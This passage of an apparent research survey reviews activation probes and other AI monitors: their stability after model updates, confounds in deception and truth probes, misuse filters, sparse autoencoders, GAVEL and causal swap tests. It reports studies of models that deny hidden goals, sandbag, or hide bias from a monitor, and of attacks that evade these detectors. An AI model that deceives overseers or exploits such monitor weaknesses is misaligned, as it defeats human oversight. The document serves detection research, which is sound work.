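Duan found that AUROC itself can fall when a model is changed. He trained probes for four purposes on two open models, then altered the models in twelve ways. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, at most 3.3% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused losses that large in 43% of cases, and about 14% ended below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile.

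A probe retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had usually moved the information without destroying it. Duan therefore tried realignment, a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, where a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. A probe can meet that standard and still have a badly placed threshold. When Shire and Kim tried realignment on their nine first-phase cases, one kind of mapping left the false positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine, and another kind did so in six.

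Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruction-trained version and a distilled version (the base model trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, and most of the changes were gains.

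Under simple assumptions, a probe still keeps 87% of the separation between the classes after a turn of 30°, because the share it keeps equals the cosine of the angle. The probes on distilled models kept between 88% and 98%, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that the probe doesn't measure. Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and that developers should test the probe directly.

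Tsatsos also concludes that such probes can be reused, but this is true only of how they rank prompts. When the base Llama 3.1 8B was updated to its instruction-trained version, he measured a gain of 0.017 in AUROC. Shire and Kim studied the same update with a different dataset and also saw AUROC rise slightly, but the false positive rate at the frozen threshold roughly doubled. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes also flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful, with rates of 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

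The disagreement with Duan about AUROC is harder to resolve. Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models had a median AUROC loss of 0.009, against 0.037 for Duan's. They say they can't explain the gap because the models, data and training all differed. Part of it may come from the choice of layer, since Duan pooled results from six layers, while Shire and Kim report the one that had worked best on the old model.

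### Probes built to move between models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, changed what the probe reads. They chose a fixed set of prompts, called anchors, and described each new prompt by how far its activations point away from those of every anchor:

distance = arccos( u · v / (|u| × |v|) )

Here u is a vector that joins the prompt's activations from many layers, v is the corresponding vector for an anchor, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on those angles can run on a completely different model, whereas ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama and Mistral models, even with activations of the same size.

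The anchored probes also withstood fine-tuning better. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes trained on XSTest lost between 0.048 and 0.081 AUROC, while anchored ones lost between 0.001 and 0.012. The losses for ordinary probes conflict with Duan's results. His XSTest probes were the most stable of his four kinds, with median losses of 0.01 or less after fine-tuning. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, so a probe's stability may depend as much on the particular update as on what the probe detects.

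Recomputing the anchors on the updated model gave no consistent benefit over keeping the old ones, so the main reason the anchors help can't be that an update moves them along with everything else and leaves the angles the same.

Probes lose more performance when moved to an unrelated model. For probes that predicted whether a model's answer was unsafe, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it was only 0.575 and 0.669, although the first figure is very uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. Bakker and Louizos also report larger losses in the share of cases caught at a 10% false positive rate than in AUROC. The threshold for that measure is set using the new model's scores, so the result doesn't show whether an old threshold would still work. An anchored probe would need the same check on stored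 harmless prompts as any other probe.

### Text classifiers after an update

Duan notes that text-based guardrails are easier to reuse across models. A classifier that reads only the user's prompt gives a prompt the same score before and after the model is updated, because it doesn't use the model's activations. Its false positive rate can still change if users start asking for different things.

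A classifier that reads answers is less protected from the update. Its threshold was chosen for the old model's answers, and the updated model might write longer answers, explain more before refusing, or discuss subjects that the old one avoided. But the classifier still gives the same text the same score, and its developer can collect and score new answers without access to the model's internals.

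In a cascade like Anthropic's, a probe that flags too much mainly wastes compute, because the text classifier can clear many of the extra cases. If the probe flags too little, some attacks never reach the classifier, including ones it would have caught.

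## Probes for deception and harm, and what they respond to

Access to a model's activations might help most with detecting deception, because a lie can read exactly like an honest answer, whereas people can usually recognise a request for malware by reading it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers have since questioned what such probes detect, and whether anyone can tell when a model is deceiving.

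### The same words under honest and deceptive instructions

One of their training sets pairs conversations that differ only in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One prompt tells the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. In both conversations, the user asks for a fact and the reply begins with the same unfinished true statement. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused this design, give the example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe trains only on the activations for the words of that statement.

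The two versions use identical words, so a text classifier that read only those words could do no better than chance. A classifier that also read the system prompt would get every pair right. Any difference in the activations must therefore come from the instruction in that prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this difference to represent the model's intent to finish the sentence deceptively, but it could also simply reflect the word "deceptive" appearing a few lines earlier.

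They made another training set from role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Their tests were further from the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another involved sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

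Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was the best of several methods at distinguishing deceptive responses from conversations unrelated to deception. The methods' performance differed less when distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones. The second comparison is more informative, because a probe could do well on the first just by detecting talk of secrets and wrongdoing.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these probes and several others on the same Llama model. The model answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862, and the one trained on role-play reached 0.941.

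In that test, every false answer followed a system prompt that described a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. The first probe's score fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, and the second's fell to 0.819.

### Truth, negation and obedience

The training data for these probes had a confound, meaning a difference in topic, tone, format or anything else that correlates with the label. A probe can learn to detect that difference instead of deception or harm.

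Researchers trained early truth probes on true and false sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes could fail when a sentence contained a negation. Suppose a model's activations contain two features. The first, a, is +1 if a city and a country belong together and −1 if they don't. The second, n, is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for one with "not" in it. A probe trained only on plain sentences can use a as its score and classify all of them correctly.

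| Sentence | a | n | Correct label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | true | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | false | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | false | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | true | −1 |

The probe gets both negated sentences wrong because it has learned to detect whether the words belong together. Adding negated sentences to the training data won't help if a and n are the only features the probe can use. A sentence is true when a × n = +1, and no weighted sum of a and n can reproduce that product. For any choice of weights, the scores of the two true sentences add up to the same total as those of the two false ones, so both true sentences can't score above both false ones. The model itself must combine a and n into a third feature, which a probe can then find if its training data include both negated and affirmative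 sentences.

Von Klinski and colleagues included a truth probe of this improved kind, with negated sentences in its training data. It distinguished true from false answers well when both followed the same character prompt, with an AUROC of 0.885. But truth was also confounded with obeying instructions, because developers train models to do both, so a false answer usually breaks a rule as well. To separate the two, the researchers asked for the answers to sums in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones.

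| What the probe trained on | AUROC, different system prompts | AUROC, same character prompt | AUROC, correct answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Plain and negated facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, negations and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

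An AUROC of 0.105 means the probe nearly always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Only one of the earlier probes beat chance on this test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built it from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and its scores were reversed on some other tests.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt demands a false answer, which separates obedience from truthfulness, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The 0.976 is better evidence, because none of the characters appeared in the training data. The researchers also warn that other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's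 prompt.

### When the label and the source coincide

Confounds are hard to avoid when each class of examples comes from a different source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, involving reasoning rather than deception, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for generalising from observations and one for choosing the best explanation, and gave them to the open model Qwen3-14B. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

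A probe for the name of the benchmark was also 100% accurate, because each type came from a single benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict in the activations. The accuracy of the probe for type fell to about 33.5%, and guessing among three types would give 33.3%. The researchers conclude that this probe had detected only format.

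That conclusion goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts also subtracts what the type predicts. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy on such data is no evidence that the model represents them. Testing whether it does would require problems of each type in each format.

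### Detectors that ignore the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* used a design of this kind for detectors that check whether a company's conduct breaks a rule. It started with a simpler test. Suppose a rule requires companies to delete personal data within 90 days, and a company keeps the data for 400 days. A detector that applies the rule should change its verdict if the rule is removed or replaced with an unrelated one.

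The researchers built a probe from the difference between the average activations for compliant and non-compliant cases. Across 20 areas of regulation, its mean AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from the wrong area. It fell to 0.563 with the rule but no description of what the company did. A direction fitted to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews reached 0.914 on the same cases, so the probe may be detecting little more than a negative tone.

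For a stricter test, the researchers wrote 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. One rule might require companies to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require them to keep records for at least 90 days. Keeping records for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while keeping them for 30 days does the reverse. As with negation, neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the answer alone, so a detector can't succeed by adding a score for the rule to a score for the scenario.

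| Detector | AUROC on the crossed cases |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 |
| Probes trained on other data | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which read text | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, which reads text and receives the rule | 0.535 |
| Language model that must answer in one token | 0.507 |
| The same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

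The text-reading guards have the same fault as the probes. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed categories of harm and cannot take a custom rule, so they can't fairly be expected to do well here. Latent Policy Guard does take a custom rule, and on other material it correctly identified which clause applied in 91% to 95% of cases. But when the researchers replaced a prohibition with a rule allowing the same thing, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

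The language model that reasoned step by step was tested on only 40 sets and used much more compute than the others. Its result shows that the crossed cases can be solved, but doesn't show that solving them requires written reasoning. For now, a guardrail that has to apply a particular rule probably needs a slower second stage, with a probe used at most to choose which cases reach it.

### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

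Misuse filters have a similar problem when a harmful and a legitimate request concern the same subject. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and similar phrasing, but one is for harmful help and the other is for legitimate work, such as analysis or authorised defence. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them.

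One researcher trained a linear probe on each of five open models, using 100 harmful requests from one public collection and 100 ordinary instructions from another. He then set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a further 100 harmful requests. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.996 on broad test data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the safe questions in XSTest, so a developer who relied on XSTest would have missed the problem.

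Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases. This isn't enough for a guardrail, which must apply one threshold to every request. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair and 6 and 5 in another, the probe has ranked both pairs correctly, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scored 8.

Changing the threshold, a simple fix that worked for Shire and Kim after a model update, helped much less here. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still between 23% and 33%. More flexible classifiers, trained on the original data, blocked no more than 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

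Two simple text classifiers trained on the same data, based on counts of words and characters, generalised even worse. Their AUROCs were above 0.97 on the broad test but below 0.57 on the pairs, so the probes used some information that these classifiers lacked. Schwarz didn't run this test on modern text-reading guard models, which might have done better.

Better training data closed most of the gap. Classifiers trained on the activations for some of the pairs and tested on others reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more. But classifiers trained the same way on word and character counts reached about 0.95, so part of the improvement may come from phrases that language models repeat when they write such pairs.

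A more realistic remedy was to train probes on about 3,000 labelled requests from many harmful and harmless categories, none of them from the pairs. With thresholds set on similar data, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets of pairs, they blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

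These results depend heavily on one person's labels, although an automated judge agreed with 94% of them and dropping the disputed pairs changed little. The main probes also received plain text instead of the models' usual chat format. Only three of the five met all the criteria Schwarz set in advance for the failure named in his title.

If a hospital's security team and a criminal send exactly the same request, a probe cannot tell them apart, however much data it was trained on. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the conversation, such as a verified account.

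### Labelling a model's deception

In the tests described so far, people could determine the right answer by checking a fact, comparing numbers or judging what a request asks for, but whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. One of these critics, Chughtai, had also worked on the 2025 deception probes.

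Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead does not, because it acts on instinct. They discuss an experiment in which training rewarded a language model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically in its summaries. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsh wording without any plan, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

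Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive or writing fiction. The insider-trading test instructs the model to play a trading bot, so it may treat the boss's question as part of a story. MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts a model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When researchers asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

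A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. But after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

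Researchers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. They are often unsure of both the goal and the belief of a language model, and in a conversation its only actions are the statements in question.

One way round this is to look for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) took this approach and found that the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can fail to generalise. But whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the model believes. An early version of one of the paper's datasets contained questions about dangerous biology, in which the user claimed that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and demanded a single letter in reply. Kretschmar and colleagues counted a wrong answer as deception if the model could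 otherwise get the question right. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, which is closer to a clumsy refusal. They have since revised the dataset.

Researchers could label a case as deceptive only when the model states a plan to mislead in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but every deceptive example would contain a written plan, so a probe might learn to detect the plan and miss deception that lacks one.

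Researchers could also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports evidence that models trained this way may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

### Training on knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, offer the most substantial reply to these criticisms. They set aside intent and train probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Their training set has 163,016 conversations. Labelling most of them requires no theory of the model's mind, because the final statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

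Many examples contain an honest or dishonest answer, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so neither the first answer nor the reply is enough on its own to predict the label. This avoids the flaw of the early truth probes. An automated check estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, but it relied on another language model's judgement rather than an independent standard.

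Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the harder question of whether such probes can detect lies that contradict nothing in the conversation. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true ones, in which a model denied a goal it didn't have. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, about 0.82 on two more and 0.63 on the last. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on seven of these models.

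The selection of examples probably made the test easier. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the deception, and honest denials where it showed none. They withheld this reasoning from the probes, so the probes couldn't rely on a written plan to detect a lie. But the test provides little evidence about how well the probes detect lies that a model tells without planning them in writing.

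It also doesn't show that activations were necessary. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method, which uses only the model's output probabilities, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the most complex probe. As Hollinsworth and colleagues point out, a monitor that sees only the transcript can't tell two identical denials apart. But one that can question the model does about as well as the probe. On a different test, in which a hint led models to abandon an answer they had consistently given, the probe was clearly better on some smaller models, while both methods were nearly perfect on the larger Qwen models.

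The worst result, the AUROC of 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when it denied having one. After they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, which supports their explanation, as does other evidence from the model's activations. Still, the argument risks being circular if a probe's failure to flag a statement counts as evidence that the model wasn't lying.

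The same difficulty arose with a model trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to behave normally with users of the free service. The model told both groups that it had no such goal. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, which may not "believe" it has the goal.

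Von Klinski and colleagues instead define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, whichever character the model is playing, because users receive the same false information either way. So if a probe's score follows the character's beliefs, one team can count the probe as accurate and the other as having failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that this dependence on the character is a practical problem for testing before release, since a probe might find nothing wrong if the harmful persona isn't active during the test.

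## Guardrails built from named features and causal mechanisms

People can't tell from a linear probe's weights whether it responds to deception, to a persona or to a word in the prompt. Reliably naming the parts of a model's activations, or testing which parts the model uses, could help them find out. Both take much more work than training a probe, so they are justified only if the extra understanding measurably improves the guardrail.

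### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known tool for splitting activations into features that people can name is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train separately from the language model. It rewrites an activation vector x in three steps. It encodes x as a list of scores, one per feature. It sets all but a few of those scores to zero, for instance by keeping only the highest. It then reconstructs x by adding up the directions that belong to the remaining features, each multiplied by its score:

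f = keep(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is the list of scores, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Some versions fix the number of active features in advance. Others let it vary and minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose x = (2.9, 0.2, 1.1) and the encoder gives four features the scores 2.9, 0.2, 1.1 and −0.5. Keeping only the two highest scores leaves the first and third features. If their directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the reconstruction is (2.9, 0, 1.1), which loses the 0.2 in the middle. Real autoencoders have far more features than the vector has numbers. For example, Google DeepMind has trained some with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B.

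The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they have to be named after training. Usually a language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and writes a description of the feature. To check the description, researchers have a model use it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. An average score over all features can make an autoencoder look more interpretable than it is, because the most frequently active features are often the hardest to interpret.

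A guardrail can use these features through a sparse probe, which is a weighted sum of a few feature scores instead of all the activations. With only a few inputs, the probe should be less likely to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, so it might work better on unfamiliar prompts. People can also read the names of its inputs.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

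In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse probes generalise better. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user wants to do harm, whether or not the model would refuse.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to the harmful prompts. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the dangerous text contained. The unfamiliar test data came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts.

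An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

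Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded useful information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, so it could draw on every feature. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The discarded information therefore mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, where features were supposed to help.

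The researchers offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, since it depends partly on the values of whoever labels the data. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also represent accidental differences between the datasets as cleanly as it represents harm, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the features for harm. Better autoencoders could fix missing or badly learned concepts, but they would not help if harmful intent has no simple description.

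The DeepMind test was limited because its linear probe was almost perfect, so features could at best have matched it. Named features might help more on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests like Schwarz's, where linear probes did much worse, but the DeepMind experiment didn't include such pairs.

### What the features did find

The autoencoder helped the researchers find a flaw in the data before they compared the probes. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences, then trained all the probes on the cleaned data. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder method, but its excellent result depended partly on this earlier use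 of the autoencoder.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler techniques could spot accidental correlations and poor data as well as sparse autoencoders could. One was to look at the texts on which an ordinary linear probe scores highest. Their early results had suggested that autoencoder features might help when training data was scarce or badly labelled, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the summary of their later work, reports no consistent advantage in difficult conditions.

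The best evidence for using features in a misuse filter comes from Anthropic, where researchers found that a feature-based classifier detected misuse of biology slightly better than linear probes. The classifier took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so it could combine clues from different places. But according to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, this method doesn't consistently beat attention probes, which can also draw on many tokens. Neither Anthropic's weapons filter nor the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini relies on named features.

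Interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. An algorithm chose the features, so the experiment made no use of anyone's understanding of them. For that reason, he would not expect a sparse probe to generalise much better even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly. He thinks a fairer test would have people read the features' names and decide which ones the classifier may use.

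Marks and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, trained on data in which gender and profession were correlated. They removed the features they judged to concern gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well on the same task. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often lack such labelled examples, since a developer willing to put that much effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data.

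One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they would have been content with features that did slightly worse than a linear probe. They took the size of the gap as a sign that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

### GAVEL: rules over named elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) starts with named concepts instead of finding features in the model and naming them afterwards. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, telling someone to click a link, or discussing taxation. GPT-4.1 wrote a few hundred example sentences for each element. The researchers then asked the protected model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, recorded the model's activations, and trained a small network on them to recognise all 23 elements in new text.

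A safety rule combines elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving up information or clicking a malicious link, is:

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks the model to write an email telling bank customers to confirm their details through a link. As the model writes, the network estimates the probability that each element is present in each short run of tokens. The highest values might be 0.95 for creating content, 0.90 for telling someone to click, 0.85 for telling someone to provide something, and 0.30 for personal information. If every threshold is 0.5, the first three elements count as present. The rule becomes "true AND (true OR true OR false)", which is true, so the system stops the answer. An engineer can see which elements triggered the rule and at which words.

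Readable rules also make mistakes easier to find. The paper gives the phishing rule twice, and the version for human readers has "grant" where the formula has "provide or give". More seriously, a charity's newsletter asking supporters to click a link also satisfies the rule.

### GAVEL's accuracy and false alarms

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, including tax scams, racist content and the encouragement of delusions, on Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, including 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects for each kind of misuse. The table gives averages over the nine kinds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed.

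| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Classifier trained on activations for each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| CAST, which uses directions in the activations | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

The activation classifier is the most informative comparison because it also used the model's internals. But it was trained on whole conversations, while GAVEL was trained on single sentences that the model revised under instruction, so the rules may not account for all of the difference. OpenAI's tool was not built to detect tax or romance scams, so its low average is weak evidence about how well reading text works in general.

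The ranking reversed on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of one public collection and 0.8% of another, compared with 3% and 0% for the activation classifier. In a million conversations like those in the first collection, GAVEL would raise about 88,000 false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful and GAVEL caught them all, about one alarm in 880 would be real. GAVEL's false positive rate on related subjects also varies within the paper. For online shopping scams, it is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in a test of which activations to use.

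Rozenfeld and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to judge the text of the conversations. GPT-4 and GAVEL each caught about 94% of misuse, averaged over the nine kinds. Without any rules, GPT-4 caught 92% and flagged about 0.1% of the harmless conversations, compared with 1% for GAVEL.

When GPT-4 was given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, its false positive rate for elections rose from 0% to 30%. The election rule requires only that the model is creating content and that the subject is electoral politics, so it would cover a school essay on voting systems. GAVEL itself flagged 1% of the harmless election conversations. Its network may therefore detect something narrower than the names of its elements suggest. That would help its accuracy but make the rules a less reliable description of what it does.

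When an attacker surrounded harmful text with harmless chatter, GAVEL caught 94% of cases and GPT-4 caught 23%. GAVEL keeps a record of every element that has appeared in the conversation, so padding cannot dilute the evidence. However, this also makes a long harmless conversation more likely to satisfy a rule by accident. GAVEL caught 73% of conversations in which a model covertly promoted a medical service, compared with 24% for GPT-4.

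Nobody designed these attacks to defeat GAVEL itself. When the attacking model was told to avoid detection, GAVEL caught only 71% of the tax scams, fewer than GPT-4 did. The system is fast enough to run on everything, adding less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B takes to produce each token.

### Swapping activations between two runs

GAVEL names its elements but does not test whether the model needs them to produce a harmful answer. The network could be reading activations that accompany the behaviour without causing it. One way to test this is to copy part of the activations from one run of a model into another run and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

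In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a task in which the model must decide whether a price lies between two bounds. They hypothesize that the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes only if both are true.

| Prompt | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
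|---|---|---|---|
| Is $12 between $5 and $10? | true | false | no |
| Is $1 between $2 and $8? | false | true | no |
| First prompt, with "below the upper bound" copied from the second | true | true | yes |

Both prompts normally produce "no". If the copied part of the activations carries the second comparison, and the model uses it, the first prompt should now produce "yes". A successful swap shows that this part affects the answer, which a probe alone could not show.

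A variable rarely sits in a few convenient positions of the vector, so the researchers look for a set of directions, Q, that carries it. The altered activation is then

new = (I − QᵀQ) × first + QᵀQ × second

The term QᵀQ × second keeps the part of the second prompt's activation that lies along those directions. The other term keeps the rest of the activation from the first prompt. Training adjusts Q so that as many swaps as possible produce the predicted answers, and the share of swaps that do measures how well the hypothesis fits.

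### Using a mechanism to predict unfamiliar cases

Huang and colleagues used such mechanisms to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Suppose the model usually answers price questions correctly by making the two comparisons, and a new question gives its prices in lira. The researchers take the part of the new run that should carry a comparison, copy it into runs on several familiar questions, and check whether each answer changes as the comparison implies. If 9 out of 10 do, the new answer gets a score of 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not use its usual, reliable method on the new question.

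They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks: the price question, identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following instructions to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter. They changed each task in two ways that left the correct method the same. They compared the swap test with the model's confidence, taken from its output probabilities, and with probes trained to predict correct answers. The table shows AUROCs for some of the unfamiliar versions, using the best of several confidence measures.

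| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price question, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who receives something, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter instruction, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

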